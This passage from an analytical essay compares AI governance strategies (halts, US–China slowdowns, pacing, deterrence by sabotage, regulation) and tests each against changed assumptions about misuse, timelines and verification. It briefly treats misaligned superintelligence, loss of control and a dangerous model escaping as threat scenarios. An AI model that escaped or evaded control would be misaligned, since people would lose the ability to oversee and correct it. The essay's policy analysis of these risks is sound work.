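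In the second scenario, the US government takes over or directs American AI development, races to superintelligence and uses it to stop rival projects. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could go wrong:

- The American lead is too short.
- Terrorists or hostile states obtain the technology.
- The race starts a war.
- The available chips or methods are not good enough.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
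- Officials abuse their new power, or cannot agree to use it.

If each of the seven failures had an independent 10% chance of happening, the project would avoid them all only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The real chances are unknown, and the failures are probably not independent, but a plan with this many conditions can easily fail even when each condition looks likely to hold.

Light regulation works only if alignment is fairly easy and defences keep up with new weapons. Barnett and Scher also call this approach untenable, because they expect governments to intervene once private AI affects national security. The Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 supports that prediction, although development continued afterwards.

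Deterrence by sabotage works only if each state can detect and disrupt a rival's project before the rival gains a decisive advantage. It also requires security at AI companies to keep out terrorists without keeping out foreign spies. Even if the standoff were stable, countries that had given up seeking dominance might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the row for the halt describes a halt that works. One that collapsed might deserve much worse ratings. They also list the beliefs that, if wrong, would change their plans. They believe that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against threats such as biological weapons, and that a misaligned superintelligence would be equally disastrous whether America or China built it. Someone who rejects the first belief has much less reason to fear a national project.

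### The five families compared

The last column of this table gives the strongest policy that would follow if all of a family's assumptions were true.

| Family | Main threat | Forecast | Schedule | Role of international institutions | Strongest policy it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Loss of control | Superintelligence within years or decades | Now, until people can show it is safe | Inspect and enforce everywhere | A worldwide halt to frontier training and related research |
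| Negotiated slowdown | Loss of control, concentrated power and war | Superintelligence around 2030 without a deal | From about 2029, for about ten years | Let the US and China check each other | A shared ceiling on capabilities that rises slowly |
| Pacing | Loss of control, and authoritarian states taking the lead | AI may soon build its own successors | Now, to gain one or two years | Add agreements with rivals to national laws | A speed limit at home that uses up no more than the lead |
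| Deterrence and national advantage | A rival's decisive advantage | Superintelligence could change the balance of power suddenly | When a rival gets close, or before it does | Small at first | Limited sabotage of a rival's project, or a government-backed race |
| Regulation and resilience | Misuse, accidents and gradual harm | Uncertain, or a slow spread over decades | Now, with regular revision | Share standards, tests and incident reports | Binding audits and a power to stop a model that proves dangerous |

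The assumptions behind a family of frameworks can limit which policies its supporters can justify. Supporters of pacing who insist that democracies stay ahead cannot justify a ten-year delay unless China slows down too. Supporters of regulation can justify stopping one dangerous model, but to justify a general halt they must believe that the next model is dangerous before anyone has tested it.

Deterrence and national advantage are in the same row because both respond to a powerful rival, but they conflict. Deterrence is meant to stop every country from building superintelligence, including the country that adopts the policy, while pursuing national advantage means racing to build it.

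### Changing one assumption at a time

Each column below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Policy | Misuse replaces loss of control | Superintelligence is 20 years away, not three | Verification fails | The US or China refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt now | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Lost | Lost |
| US–China slowdown | Weaker | Lost for now | Lost | Lost |
| Waiting period at home | Mostly lost | Weaker | Survives | Survives within the lead |
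| Threat of sabotage | Lost | Weaker | Lost | Survives |
| Race for a national lead | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger if alignment is easy |
| Audits, reporting and resilience | Stronger | Survives | Mostly survives | Survives |

**Misuse instead of loss of control.** Suppose AI reliably follows its users' instructions, and the danger comes from the users. A company could then safely hold a very powerful model as long as it controlled access. Governments would have reason to require strong security and limit open release, but not to stop every developer. A halt would still make sense to someone who thought that every safeguard would eventually fail and no defence against engineered pathogens would work. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want an Off Switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists. Their argument supports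 only having the ability to halt AI.

A slowdown would still be partly justified. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A also expects it to reduce job losses and the concentration of power, and to give governments more time to make policy. Publishing nearly all AI research would be harder to defend, because criminals with enough chips could use the research to train a model without safeguards. Amodei's waiting period would do little, since it restricts a company's own research. A similar wait before public release would be more useful.

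The case for a national lead is stronger if the winner no longer has to fear its own AI, but the risks of war and abuse of power remain. Threats of sabotage do not deter a criminal who has no data centre to lose, although the chip tracking that usually accompanies these threats would still help.

Many people are unsure which danger is greater. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that theories of how loss of control would happen remain underdeveloped, and that governments cannot rely on probability estimates alone. It finds that the evidence justifies continued monitoring, especially as AI becomes more autonomous. Monitoring is much cheaper than a halt, so governments need less certainty to justify it.

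If the danger is twenty years away instead of three, a 20-year ban that began today would end just as the danger arrived, after two decades of lost benefits. A deal like Plan A would probably collapse before then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. Alexander similarly concedes in Astral Codex Ten that the argument for the plan is wrong if the 2040s will bring only a few impressive inventions.

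*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares strategies by how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to align. If it is less than five years away, the paper favours a national lead if alignment is easy and a moratorium if alignment is very hard. If it is more than 20 years away, the paper favours cooperative regulation however hard alignment is, because researchers and governments have time to learn. Racing too early would speed up AI development and worsen rivalry without securing a national lead any sooner.

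The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible. It also treats the difficulty of alignment as known, but a government that saw a 20% chance that alignment is very hard might still prefer a moratorium because guessing wrong could do so much harm. An uncertain government can make more use of the finding that it is fairly easy to move from cooperation to a moratorium but hard to move from a race to cooperation, because the race destroys trust.

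Preparation can be justified even if forecasts place advanced AI far in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that safety policy assume the shorter plausible forecasts, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building test facilities too early. It recommends basing support for workers on job losses and wage changes that governments can observe. The argument for acting early supports funding inspectors and laboratories, but it supports halting AI development less well, because a premature halt would be much more expensive.

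**Verification fails.** If governments cannot tell whether a rival has a secret project, a halt could survive only as a promise, and the precedent is poor. The Biological Weapons Convention, which Barnett and Scher cite as an example of cooperation, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Plan A depends on verification. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the plan could tolerate a partial or clumsy implementation because verification and transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. Without verification, even the plan's last resort of destroying a rival's new chips is unreliable, because a government may not know where they are.

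Deterrence is also weaker when a state cannot see a rival's project, because it does not know when to attack. Racing becomes harder to manage too, because a government that cannot measure its lead does not know how much it can slow down to work on safety. Domestic measures are less affected, since a country can still inspect its own companies, and a hospital's defences work even if a foreign laboratory lies about what it is doing.

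If a small country refuses to join an international agreement, a coalition can restrict its supply of chips. If the United States or China refuses, a worldwide halt or a joint slowdown is no longer possible, though the other country could still slow down as far as its lead allows. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might halt first to buy time for talks and show that it takes the danger seriously, so a refusal need not be final.

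If a rival refuses an agreement, deterrence remains an option because it does not need the rival's consent. The refusal also strengthens the case for racing, but only for those who think the winner could control its AI. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, the refusal makes the world more dangerous without making a race any safer.

A state that leaves an agreement late may be more dangerous than one that never joins. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040 and the chips survived, a new race would begin with about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

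### Measures that several families can support

People with very different forecasts can agree on what to do first. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology. They all support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and detailed safety reports from developers. They also agree that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous.

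The reason for reporting differs from one family to the next. Supporters of a ban want to know when a system is getting out of control. Pacing requires data on how fast models are improving, and deterrence works better when reporting keeps governments from mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Supporters of resilience want hospitals and software companies to learn from one another's incidents.

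A channel between governments for reporting AI incidents can help prevent a war over an accidental attack, give negotiators practice at working together, and warn other countries that a dangerous model has escaped. None of these uses requires agreement about when superintelligence will arrive. Barnett and Scher likewise consider emergency response plans useful in all four of their scenarios.

The frameworks agree only partly on security. Every family has reason to keep the weights of the most dangerous models from criminals, at least while defences are weak. But deterrence leaves room for foreign spies, Plan A would publish algorithms that Barnett and Scher want to protect, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept some open-weight releases as part of resilience. A law that required only "strong security" would obscure these differences until someone had to enforce it.

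Governments also agree on broad aims more than talk of an AI race suggests. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, expecting to find competing blocs, but found convergence on equivalent priorities. Shared priorities commit governments to less than shared obligations would. Even popular measures can fail if they all depend on the same few people. Mina Narayanan and colleagues warn that adopting several policies at once could overburden auditors and outside experts, so training more of them would help almost every family of frameworks.

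### Whether authors choose the policy first

People may choose assumptions to suit the policies they already favour. Someone who wants a ban may find reasons to think alignment is hard, and someone who dislikes regulation may prefer evidence that AI is spreading slowly. Barnett and Scher's ratings favour the halt that their institute campaigns for. Richard Ngo's critique of Plan A, which he called "Selective Optimism", raises a related problem. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo found it hard to tell which events Plan A recommended and which it included because they seemed realistic.

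The sides also seem to disagree about much more than individual facts. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" and offers the group's entire body of work as its strongest reply. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to identify a middle ground. When people accept or reject a set of beliefs as a whole, outsiders have good reason to suspect that something other than evidence links those beliefs.

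Some evidence counts against this suspicion. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans. By November 2025 they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, and they published the change even though it weakened their case for urgency. Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

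Writing out a policy as a story can reveal missing steps, a method that Kokotajlo and his co-authors call "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. But it is a weak check on the author's assumptions, because the author also decides what happens next. Predictions on which the two sides disagree are better evidence. In their joint essay, both sides thought AI might master even the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the result favours neither side because both had allowed for it. Both sides said they were working on measures that would distinguish their two futures.

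Readers can check assumptions about chips, auditors or the speed of AI progress without knowing why an author made them, because a bad motive does not make an assumption false. They can also ask whether the author would change the policy if the assumption changed. Someone who would demand the same immediate ban whether superintelligence was three or fifty years away is not relying on a forecast, so a better forecast would not settle the disagreement.
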